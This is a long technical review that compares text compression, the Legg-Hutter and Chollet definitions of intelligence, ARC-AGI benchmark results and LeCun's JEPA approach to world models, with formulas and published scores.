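In 1999, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a text compression test. A machine passes Turing's test if judges can't tell its side of a typed conversation from a person's. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain his reasoning in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. A machine fails the Turing test by saying something a person would be unlikely to say. A program that compressed a huge collection of dialogue extremely well could predict which replies are likely, so it could pass. This applies the perfect-predictor claim to conversation. A compression test also gives a number instead of a pass or fail, and doesn't need judges. Legg and Hutter put the best compressors of the time at about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people at about 1.

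Hutter turned the idea into a contest, the Hutter Prize, in 2006. Contestants first had to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, and since 2020 one gigabyte, the file that Delétang and colleagues used to test Chinchilla. The size of an entry includes the program that unpacks it, which has to run on one processor core, without a graphics card, within about two days. In 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to about 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character.

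That is below the 1 bit per character that Legg and Hutter gave for people, but the winning program, which combines the predictions of many small models, can't hold a conversation. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the file contains a lot of markup, which is easier to predict than prose. Still, Shlegeris and colleagues similarly found that small language models beat people at prediction, though these models lack people's general ability. Legg and Hutter mention a related criticism, that even a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose AI.

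The prize counts the unpacking program as part of the compressed size, so any outside knowledge that contestants build into the program increases that size. A language model's loss includes no such penalty. The record is 11.1 percent of the original size, and Chinchilla's 8.3 percent beats it only if we leave out the size of the model.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from around the same time as Mahoney's proposal, is closer to an IQ test. A question might give the letters a, d, g, j and ask for the next one. Kolmogorov complexity would be a natural measure of how hard each question is, but nobody can compute it, so the test uses a variant by Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

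Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) }

Here p is a program that prints x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 30. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the right answer is objective. Trials on people gave intuitively reasonable results, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. They objected that the test-taker only watches, and wrote that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

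### The Legg–Hutter measure

Their own measure scores an agent that acts. Legg and Hutter had collected some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make it exact, they take every environment μ that a program can describe and add up how well an agent π does in each:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and this reward has an upper limit. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The weights favour simple environments, just as Solomonoff's prior favours short programs. Doing well in one environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as doing equally well in 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions.

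This measure scores an agent by the rewards it earns. Compression enters only through the weights, whereas Mahoney's test measures it directly. Still, an agent that can find short descriptions of its surroundings has an advantage under these weights, and AIXI, which predicts with every program, gets the highest possible score.

The measure does favor agents that learn quickly, because an agent doesn't know which environment it is in and loses reward while it finds out. But it doesn't lower an agent's score for knowledge that its designers built in. Two agents that earn the same rewards get the same score, even if one started with a detailed guide to the environments that count most toward the score.

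*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the measure's major downside is that it is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments, with something like Levin's Kt replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K). The results would still depend on the choice of reference machine.

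### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task isn't evidence of intelligence unless we know how the system acquired it. Developers with unlimited data, or unlimited knowledge to build in, can give a system as much skill as they like. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used that ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence.

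François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience. He also thinks any measure of intelligence needs a range of tasks, and he chose the tasks that matter to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all possible agents on a single absolute scale.

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet would use tasks that need only the knowledge people seem to be born with. He takes his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The list includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be added and compared, and that space has distances, insides and outsides. It excludes language and learned symbols such as arrows.

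### Chollet's formula

In Chollet's formal version, a system trains on examples of a task and then produces a program, which has to cope alone with new situations. The system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ ωθ Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much solving it matters. C is a possible course of training, p(C) is its probability, and the sum covers only training that leads to a solution. G is how hard it is to generalize from the training to the test, P is relevant prior knowledge, and E is relevant experience. Intelligence is therefore skill times the difficulty of generalizing, divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience.

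All three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity. Write S for the shortest program that solves the task, S₀ for the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and A for the system before training. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can consult y. Then

G = K(S | S₀, A) / K(S)

P = (K(S) − K(S | A)) / K(S)

E = Σ [ K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dₜ) ] / K(S)

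where Aₜ is the system at step t of its training and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. E therefore counts only information that is relevant to the task and still new to the system.

Suppose solving a task takes a 1,000-bit program, and two systems each start with 200 of those bits and end up equally skilled. The training examples supply the other 800 bits. One system is a fast learner that learns each piece of information the first time it appears, while the other is a slow learner that has to see it ten times. The repeats count as experience for the slow learner because the information is still new to it. The table adds a system whose engineers programmed in the solution, and assumes that G is 0.5 for the two learners.

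| System | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. By Chollet's measure, the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent as the slow one on this task, and the system with the built-in solution has no intelligence.

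G can't be greater than 1 − P, because a system that already contains most of the solution has little left to generalize. The ratio for any task is therefore at most (1 − P)/(P + E). More prior knowledge lowers this limit because it reduces the numerator and increases the denominator.

This measure is uncomputable for the same reason as the Legg–Hutter measure. It also leaves out computing time and energy. Chollet presents his definition as useful for building tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

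### Is the shortest explanation the best preparation?

Chollet's definition uses the mathematics of compression, but he denies that compressing past experience is enough for intelligence. He argues that preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression", where a policy is a rule for choosing responses. The shortest policy that would have worked so far leaves out everything that hasn't yet been useful, some of which the learner may need later. For example, Chollet says a ten-year-old would not be well educated if they had learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned them the most candy so far.

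He also gives an example in which a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if x is above zero". The next point is −0.1, which is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

This shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that longer rules usually do better. If the label of −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

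The objection also applies only to compressing a policy, which has to produce the right responses and nothing more. A compressor of the full record has to encode everything that happened, including details that didn't matter at the time. Solomonoff's predictor also keeps every program that fits the data, not just the shortest, so in Chollet's example it would keep both rules until the third point ruled out the shorter one.

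A stronger reply is that compressing a small amount of data well is efficient learning. In a prequential code, the learner encodes each piece of data before training on it, so a fast learner produces a shorter code. Suppose two learners both start with a loss of 3 bits per token and drop to 1 bit, one after 1,000 tokens and the other after 100,000. They reach the same final loss, but over a million tokens the fast learner's code takes 1,002,000 bits and the slow learner's takes 1,200,000. If the total also includes the program each learner started with, it accounts for both prior knowledge and experience, much as Chollet's P and E do.

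The reply works only when data is scarce. Over 10 billion tokens, the slow learner is still only 198,000 bits behind, about 0.002 percent of the total. A language model's loss on a large part of the internet is therefore a very poor measure of how quickly it learns. Compression also has no counterpart to G. A learner can get a short code by quickly picking up patterns that never change, while Chollet gives credit only for coping with situations that differ from its training.

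### The first two ARC tests

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill in every enclosed area. The rules draw only on core knowledge, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help.

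Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which runs competitions on these puzzles. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews past results. The 2020 winner solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best score reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, in which a network trains further on a puzzle's own examples before answering. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026. Models that reason at length score close to the maximum, according to *PotARCin* (2026), which examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse.

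Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, combines several rules. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for the older kind. ARC Prize reports that the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents each. The goal for 2026 was 85 percent within strict limits on computing. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed it in the results the foundation released on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent.

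Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on millions of similar puzzles. The developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. It cites a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model had seen a fair amount of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material contributed to the model's score.

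### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 by 64 grid, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. The test is built on Chollet's definition, but its designers used compression to check that each game was different from the others. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. Sutskever made a similar comparison in his Simons Institute talk, where two files have structure in common if they compress better together.

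The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a strong human tester needs h actions to complete a level and an AI needs a, the AI scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Thinking between actions does not lower the score, so the score measures how much experience the AI needs in the game, but not how much computing it uses or how much it had learned beforehand.

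ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

When the benchmark was released in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent, and The Decoder reports a score of 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. The next results came from two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other also preserves its private reasoning from one action to the next.

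| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones are from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. A complete run cost about $26,000 with the standard setup and $19,000 with the other setup, which needed less repeated thinking.

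Letting a model keep its reasoning seems fair in a test of learning. OpenAI found that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for this test.

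With one program written for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The skill came largely from the programmers.

ARC Prize also describes how GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of a new game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. This looks a lot like learning by compression, but the foundation didn't test whether the model's success depended on doing this.

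### Solving puzzles by compressing them

Several small systems tackle ARC puzzles by compression with little or no pretraining. For each puzzle, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC (2025) trains a new, randomly initialized network to describe the puzzle's grids in as few bits as possible. The resulting description determines the system's answer for the missing grid.

The developer of another solver, mdlARC, got the idea partly from Sutskever's talk and the reading he recommended. The "mdl" stands for minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one with the shortest total code. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes the first version, a transformer with 28 million parameters. Most earlier networks had learned to predict only the answer grids. The developer trained this one to predict the starting grids too, for all the puzzles at once, hoping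 that patterns common to many puzzles would help it compress each of them.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot to search for short programs that reproduce the examples. An evolutionary search proposes the programs, guided by handwritten routines that recognize patterns based on core knowledge, and the system has no neural network.

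| Solver | What it starts with | Test (public puzzles) | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network design only | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card |
| mdlARC, first version | Examples from other puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | 27.5% | $2 for everything |
| mdlARC, second version | Examples from other puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% | $0.67 for everything |
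| AlexNot | Handwritten routines | ARC-AGI-2 | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |

The costs for mdlARC include training the network from scratch, while published costs for language models usually leave out pretraining. The second version of mdlARC also solved 7 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the winning program from 2025, which had scored 24 percent on its own, and the combination scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard.

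These scores are impressive for the price, but it's less clear that compression explains them. The developer of mdlARC first thought it worked because it predicted the starting grids. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that the improved version no longer predicts them, and that restoring this step gives about the same score, around 40 percent. Other changes lowered the score much more. The network receives each cell's position in a form that lines up the starting grid with the answer grid. Removing this alignment cut the score to 24 percent, as did removing the label that marks which examples belong to the same puzzle. Training on each puzzle separately cut it to 20 percent.

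The last result fits the idea that compressing related things together helps. But a person built knowledge about space into the way the network receives positions. The developer also trained it on rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles, which teaches it that rotation and colour often don't matter. The developer dislikes having had to do this. In Chollet's terms, some of the performance came from prior knowledge (P).

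AlexNot also depends on more than compression. It uses description length to choose the better of two programs, but it first has to find them, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Case and Danger titled one section of their paper "Compression Is Not All You Need".

### What the scores mean under each definition

The ARC results are hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence is low loss on text. In March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first, though they predict text far better than people do. Either these puzzles test something that isn't essential to intelligence, or predicting text well isn't the same as being intelligent. Because the puzzles are easy for most people and need almost no knowledge, the results are some of the best evidence against the pretraining-only claim. Like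 other failures by today's models, they hardly affect the perfect-predictor claim. Models also do well on the puzzles once they have learned to reason through reinforcement learning, though we can't tell how much of that success comes from pretraining.

The Legg–Hutter measure scores performance regardless of what produced it. GPT-6 Astra did very well in dozens of games whose rules it had to discover, which is roughly the kind of test Legg and Hutter proposed. But people designed all of these games to suit people, so they are a narrow sample of the environments the measure covers.

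GPT-6 Astra needed less experience within the games than most of the human testers, and in that sense it learned more efficiently than they did. But Chollet's formula also includes what a system knew before the first move, so Astra could still score lower by his definition. Suppose that a model starts with 90 percent of what it needs to solve a game (P = 0.9) and picks up the other 10 percent by playing (E = 0.1), while a person starts with 50 percent (P = 0.5) and picks up the rest (E = 0.5). The model's ratio can't exceed 0.1, while the person's can be as high as 0.5, even though the model needed much less experience in the game.

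Those figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. People don't start from nothing either, since an adult tester has spent decades handling objects and has probably played video games. If we count pretraining as experience instead of prior knowledge, language models score far worse, because P can't be greater than 1 but E has no upper limit.

The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for, but only the companies know how many similar games their models trained on between March and September. The rise from 0.5 to 99.9 percent over that period could reflect better general learning, practice on similar games, the change of setup, or all three. Scores also rose steeply under the standard setup, so the change of setup can't explain the whole rise.

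The small solvers are better evidence about efficient learning, because we know roughly what they were trained on. They can solve a fair number of ARC puzzles after seeing very little data, and CompressARC does so by compressing one puzzle at a time. This supports the reply that compressing scarce data is a form of efficient learning. But ARC-AGI-1 is now the easiest of the three tests, and none of these solvers has been shown to learn an unfamiliar game.

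The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. A score alone therefore can't show which system is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. The developer of mdlARC suggests banning artificially generated puzzles from the first two tests and ranking systems by how little data they need. Such a ranking might include one model entered in the 2026 competition. Faisal reports that it has 76 million parameters, was trained from scratch, and scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, higher than the winning score a year earlier.

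## Predicting tokens or predicting abstract representations

Yann LeCun thinks that predicting the next token suits text but won't lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system also has to learn from images, video and other sensory data, which contain a lot of detail that can't be predicted and doesn't need to be. For such data, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes latent-space prediction, which trains a model to predict a learned representation of missing data instead of the data itself. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop this approach, and that he sees language models as essentially a dead end.

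### Unpredictable detail

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the proposal, gives the example of a driver on a tree-lined road, who may need to anticipate what other cars will do but not where each leaf will be. A model that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame will get the leaves wrong, however good it is.

Early video predictors also produced blurry frames, because researchers trained them to output the single frame with the smallest squared error. If a car is equally likely to turn left or right, the best single frame by that measure shows a faint car in both places. A language model avoids this because it can give every token in a finite vocabulary its own probability. In *World Models*, slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) accepted that predicting the data itself "works great for text" but said it doesn't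 work for high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data.

That is too strong as a general rule, since Chinchilla predicted images one byte at a time and compressed them better than PNG. Noise needn't use up much of a model's capacity either, since random data has low epiplexity. A more serious problem is wasting capacity on detail that is predictable but useless, such as the texture of bark. Saving a bit on bark lowers the loss as much as saving a bit on the cars, and the same is true in text of commas and the murderer's name.

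LeCun also argues that text is too small a part of what people learn from. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as a language model. In his 2026 slides the ratio is about 1.2, mainly because he cut his estimate of what each optic nerve fibre carries from 10 bytes a second to 1. Bytes are a poor measure because, by his own account, much of what the eye receives is irrelevant detail. His claim that most human and animal knowledge is non-verbal is a better argument and doesn't depend on these figures.

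### Compounding errors

The 2024 slides also contain LeCun's best-known argument against generating text token by token. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that each token makes the answer wrong, is 1 percent, then 37 percent of 100-token answers are correct, but only 0.004 percent of 1,000-token answers are. Halving e only doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same reliability. LeCun concluded that these models were "doomed" without a major redesign.

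The arithmetic is right, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that it assumes the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (PPC Land) reports that his slides for a New York University seminar included it, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

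The result changes if the model can recover from mistakes. Suppose it still has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, but once it is wrong, it has a 10 percent chance of getting back on track at each step. As the text gets longer, the chance that the model is on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent. Few long texts will be free of mistakes, but the final answer will usually be right. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives the example of a model that reaches a wrong answer while reasoning, then revises it. Miranda suggests testing which formula better fits the success rates of models that work with a proof checker, since the checker can reject a bad step and let the model try again.

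Later results have also weakened the objection. In 2024, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things these models were not good for. In his 2026 slides, he leaves out the formula and asks why AI can win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. That is a fair question about robots, but winning the Olympiad involves writing long proofs, which the formula implied these models couldn't do.

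### How a JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Take an image with one region hidden. Call the visible part x and the hidden part y. A context encoder turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, and a target encoder turns y into another list, s_y. (In practice, the target encoder usually sees the whole image, and training uses only its output for the hidden region.) A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x:

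s_x = f(x)

s_y = f̄(y)

ŝ_y = g(s_x, z)

The extra input z can supply information about y that x doesn't contain. In I-JEPA, an image model from 2023, it only tells the predictor which region to predict. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target:

loss = ‖ŝ_y − s_y‖²

For video, x might be one segment of a clip and y the next. Because the model learns the target representation too, the encoder can drop whatever the predictor can't predict, such as the positions of leaves. After training, researchers usually discard the predictor and use the encoder's output for other tasks, or keep both for planning.

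The freedom to drop information also allows a trivial solution, called collapse, in which both encoders output the same constant for every image. Every prediction is then perfect and the loss is zero, but the representation contains no information about the image.

The usual defence is to stop training from adjusting the target encoder directly. After each step, the target encoder's parameters θ̄ instead move slightly towards the context encoder's parameters θ:

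θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.996, a common value, each step closes 0.4 percent of the gap. The context encoder has to match a target that changes slowly and that it can't immediately make easier to match. This often works, but Gögl and Yau (2026) point out in *Var-JEPA* that constant encoders would still have zero loss. One disadvantage LeCun lists for such methods is that "we don't completely understand why it works".

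LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, adds a penalty that a collapsed network can't escape. It takes the representations e₁ … e_N of a batch of images, projects them onto many random directions a, and measures how far each set of projections is from a standard bell curve:

SIGReg = average over a of T(a·e₁, …, a·e_N)

Here T is a statistical test of that difference. A constant encoder puts all the projections at a single point, so it scores badly on the test in every direction. The penalty forces representations to spread out, but it doesn't guarantee that the differences between them are useful.

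### Why a low JEPA loss isn't compression

A language model's loss is a code length because a receiver can recover the exact text from the code. A receiver generally can't recover an image from a JEPA's representation, because the encoder may discard part of the image. Suppose a model predicts y from x, and y consists of ten fair coin flips and one bit that x determines. Any code that lets a receiver who knows x recover y needs at least 10 bits on average. A JEPA can reach a loss of zero by encoding only the predictable bit, or by encoding nothing about y.

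The loss also depends on an arbitrary scale. Dividing every number in the representations by 10 makes the loss 100 times smaller without changing the information they contain. LeJEPA's penalty fixes the scale but doesn't determine which information the encoder keeps. So we can't compare two JEPAs by their losses the way we compare two language models by their bits per byte.

It's possible in principle to turn such a loss into probabilities. LeCun treats it as an energy F(x, y), which is low when y fits x, and describes energies as being like negative log probabilities that nobody has normalized. Normalizing them gives

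p(y | x) = e^(−F(x, y)) / Σ e^(−F(x, y′))

where the sum runs over every possible y′. For images the sum is far too large to compute. For a collapsed JEPA it's easy, because F is zero for every y and all possibilities are equally likely. If y has eight possible values, the code takes 3 bits, the same as a uniform guess. The loss is perfect and the compression is nil.

LeCun recommends abandoning probabilistic models, so he wouldn't count this as a defect. But it means the theory behind the sufficiency argument, including Solomonoff's bound, doesn't directly cover JEPAs, so a claim that a JEPA has modelled the world has to rest on tests of what its representations can do.

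### Video and robots

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learns by predicting representations of hidden parts of videos. It trained on a million hours of unlabelled video and a million images. LeCun calls it the best video representation system in the world, and says V-JEPA models have learned "some level of common sense" about physics. Another version takes a robot's actions as input. To plan, the robot tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses one whose predicted outcome is close to the representation of the goal.

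LeCun has a company to promote, so direct comparisons are more useful than his verdict. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in a simulation of a point moving on a plane. The observations mixed the point's position and velocity with irrelevant features and random noise. Two models used the same predictive network, but one predicted the future representation and the other predicted the future observation. They did about equally well on short, easy tasks. As the noise and the number of planning steps increased, the model that predicted representations did better, and its lead was largest on tasks that took 25 steps.

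Cui and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. If a representation has k dimensions, their bound on planning error includes a term for lost information,

Σ σᵢ², summed over i > k

where the σᵢ measure, from largest to smallest, the independent patterns in how actions change the world. Adding dimensions makes this term smaller but means that the model needs more examples to learn from. Predicting the raw observation is the extreme case, with nothing lost and the most to learn. The simulation suited latent-space prediction, because the researchers had filled the observations with noise that didn't matter.

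They also tested planning on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. They used DINO-WM, which predicts the representations that an existing image network produces. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

| Representation | 25 steps ahead | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 of the image network | 64.0 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Layer 12, duplicated | 68.0 | 23.3 | 8.0 |
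| Layers 6 and 12 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 14.0 |

Adding an earlier layer helped more than duplicating the last one, so the last layer had lost information that was useful for planning. The steep decline is also relevant to LeCun's argument about compounding errors. This kind of planner repeatedly feeds its predictor's output back into the predictor, much as a language model does with tokens. If errors were independent and permanent, 64 percent success at 25 steps would imply 41 percent at 50 and 26 percent at 75. The real figures were much lower, though longer tasks may be harder in other ways. Replanning after each action limits the effect of errors, just as checking its work helps a language model.

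Impressive output from a generative video model is weak evidence that it has a good world model. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora, LeCun wrote that pixel-level prediction was "a terrible idea" for training a world model for recognition or planning, as The Decoder reports. But many generators don't predict raw pixels. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) describes how an autoencoder first compresses images into a smaller code, which the generator then learns to produce. Squared error on pixels largely ignores fine texture, so developers train the autoencoder with additional losses that reward realistic detail. Like a JEPA, these generators work with learned representations, but only theirs have to contain enough information to produce a convincing picture.

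Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that tests of physical reasoning separate how realistic a video looks from whether its physics is right. Kim also warns that a model trained only on video may be unable to predict the effects of its own actions. This applies to JEPAs as much as to generators. To learn those effects, the model needs data about actions or further assumptions about causes.

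### What happens when a JEPA learns from text

Pure latent-space prediction hasn't become a standard way to train on text. In July 2026, Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, offered an explanation based on the squared-error loss. For a given context c, the best single prediction is the average of the possible targets, and the loss splits into two parts:

E‖ŝ − s‖² = E‖ŝ − E[s | c]‖² + E[Var(s | c)]

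A better predictor can reduce the first part. The other part is the spread of the targets around their average, which no predictor can reduce while the representations stay the same.

In the sentence "The test came back ___", "positive" and "negative" might be equally likely. A language model can represent both possibilities by giving each word a probability of 1/2. If a JEPA's encoder represents the words as +1 and −1, the best prediction is 0, which stands for neither word, and the loss is 1. Moving the two representations to +0.1 and −0.1 cuts the loss to 0.01, and making them identical cuts it to zero. Minimizing the loss therefore favors an encoder that erases the difference between a positive and a negative test.

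Averaging does little harm when the alternatives mean nearly the same thing. If the missing words could be either "the light went out" or "the lamp went off", a point halfway between their representations is still a good summary. Averaging becomes a problem when the alternatives differ in ways that matter.

Dinh and Vo trained an I-JEPA on 100,000 photographs and a text version, T-JEPA, on 100,000 sentences from web pages. Both models used large transformers, slow-moving target encoders and the same training schedule. In each sentence, the researchers hid up to five spans of one to five tokens.

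The image model trained smoothly. In the text model, the estimated information that the visible words provided about the hidden representation stayed below half a bit. At step 9,340, the loss on unseen sentences rose sharply, and the effective number of dimensions in the representation later fell from about 4.7 to 1.6. The spread of possible targets at that step was about twice as large for text as for images. The spread for text then shrank to almost nothing because the encoder had mapped all the tokens to a small region. Repeating the text experiment with five different samples of sentences gave the same pattern.

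They then trained several text encoders on 3 million sentences, froze them and tested their representations. BERT learns to assign probabilities to hidden tokens. Barlow Twins learns similar representations for two altered copies of a sentence, with a penalty for redundancy.

| Encoder | Film reviews, two classes | Sentence pairs, three classes | Retrieval score for fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
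| BERT | 81.9% | 59.7% | 14.4 |
| Barlow Twins, hidden tokens | 64.3% | 45.6% | 0 |
| T-JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% | 0 |

T-JEPA did no better than chance on either classification task. A test of BYOL, a related method with a slow-moving target encoder, also supports the explanation. BYOL scored about 50 percent on film reviews when it trained on sentences with hidden tokens, but 61.8 percent when the researchers replaced tokens with plausible alternatives instead, perhaps because this left no gaps with several possible answers.

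This is good evidence that the plain JEPA recipe fails on text, but weaker evidence about why. Dinh and Vo estimated the spread for text by sampling different completions from a language model, but for images they used altered copies of the real hidden region, which never contain a different object that might have been there. The comparison therefore probably understates how ambiguous images are. The main experiments also relied on slow-moving target encoders to prevent collapse, and the researchers chose a training schedule that would make any collapse easy to observe. They argue that LeJEPA's penalty wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because it controls how representations spread out overall and not how well the context predicts them.

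LLM-JEPA, which LeCun helped develop, is consistent with these results. It keeps token prediction as its main loss and adds a JEPA loss, so the model still has to distinguish "positive" from "negative".

### Methods that combine the two

In LeCun's original proposal, varying the latent variable z was supposed to address the averaging problem by making the predictor produce different plausible outcomes. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026), earlier JEPAs never used z to represent what a hidden region might contain. For example, I-JEPA makes a single prediction for a gap in a street scene, even though the gap could hide a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal.

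Their S-JEPA draws z at random from a distribution that depends on the visible part of the image. During training, another network sees the hidden part too and chooses a suitable z, and a penalty limits how much it can give away:

loss = E‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + β KL(q‖p)

Here q is the distribution of z when the target is visible, p is the distribution when the target is hidden, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues turned the predictions back into pictures, different draws of z gave different objects. The pictures varied about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions like sky or grass. A linear classifier on the frozen representations identified ImageNet photographs with 78.3 percent accuracy, against 77.5 percent for an I-JEPA of the same size, a small gain that comes from single runs. The model's uncertainty correlated only weakly with where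 in an image its predictions were wrong (0.16 on average).

S-JEPA's loss is related to a code length for the representation, not the image. Gögl and Yau's Var-JEPA adds decoders that reconstruct the data. Its training objective is a lower bound on log p(x, y), the log probability of the original data. With the standard weights, the objective therefore gives an upper bound on a code length for data stored at a fixed numerical precision. Var-JEPA thus has a link to compression that an ordinary JEPA lacks, which supports Gögl and Yau's view that the divide between JEPAs and generative models is "largely rhetorical".

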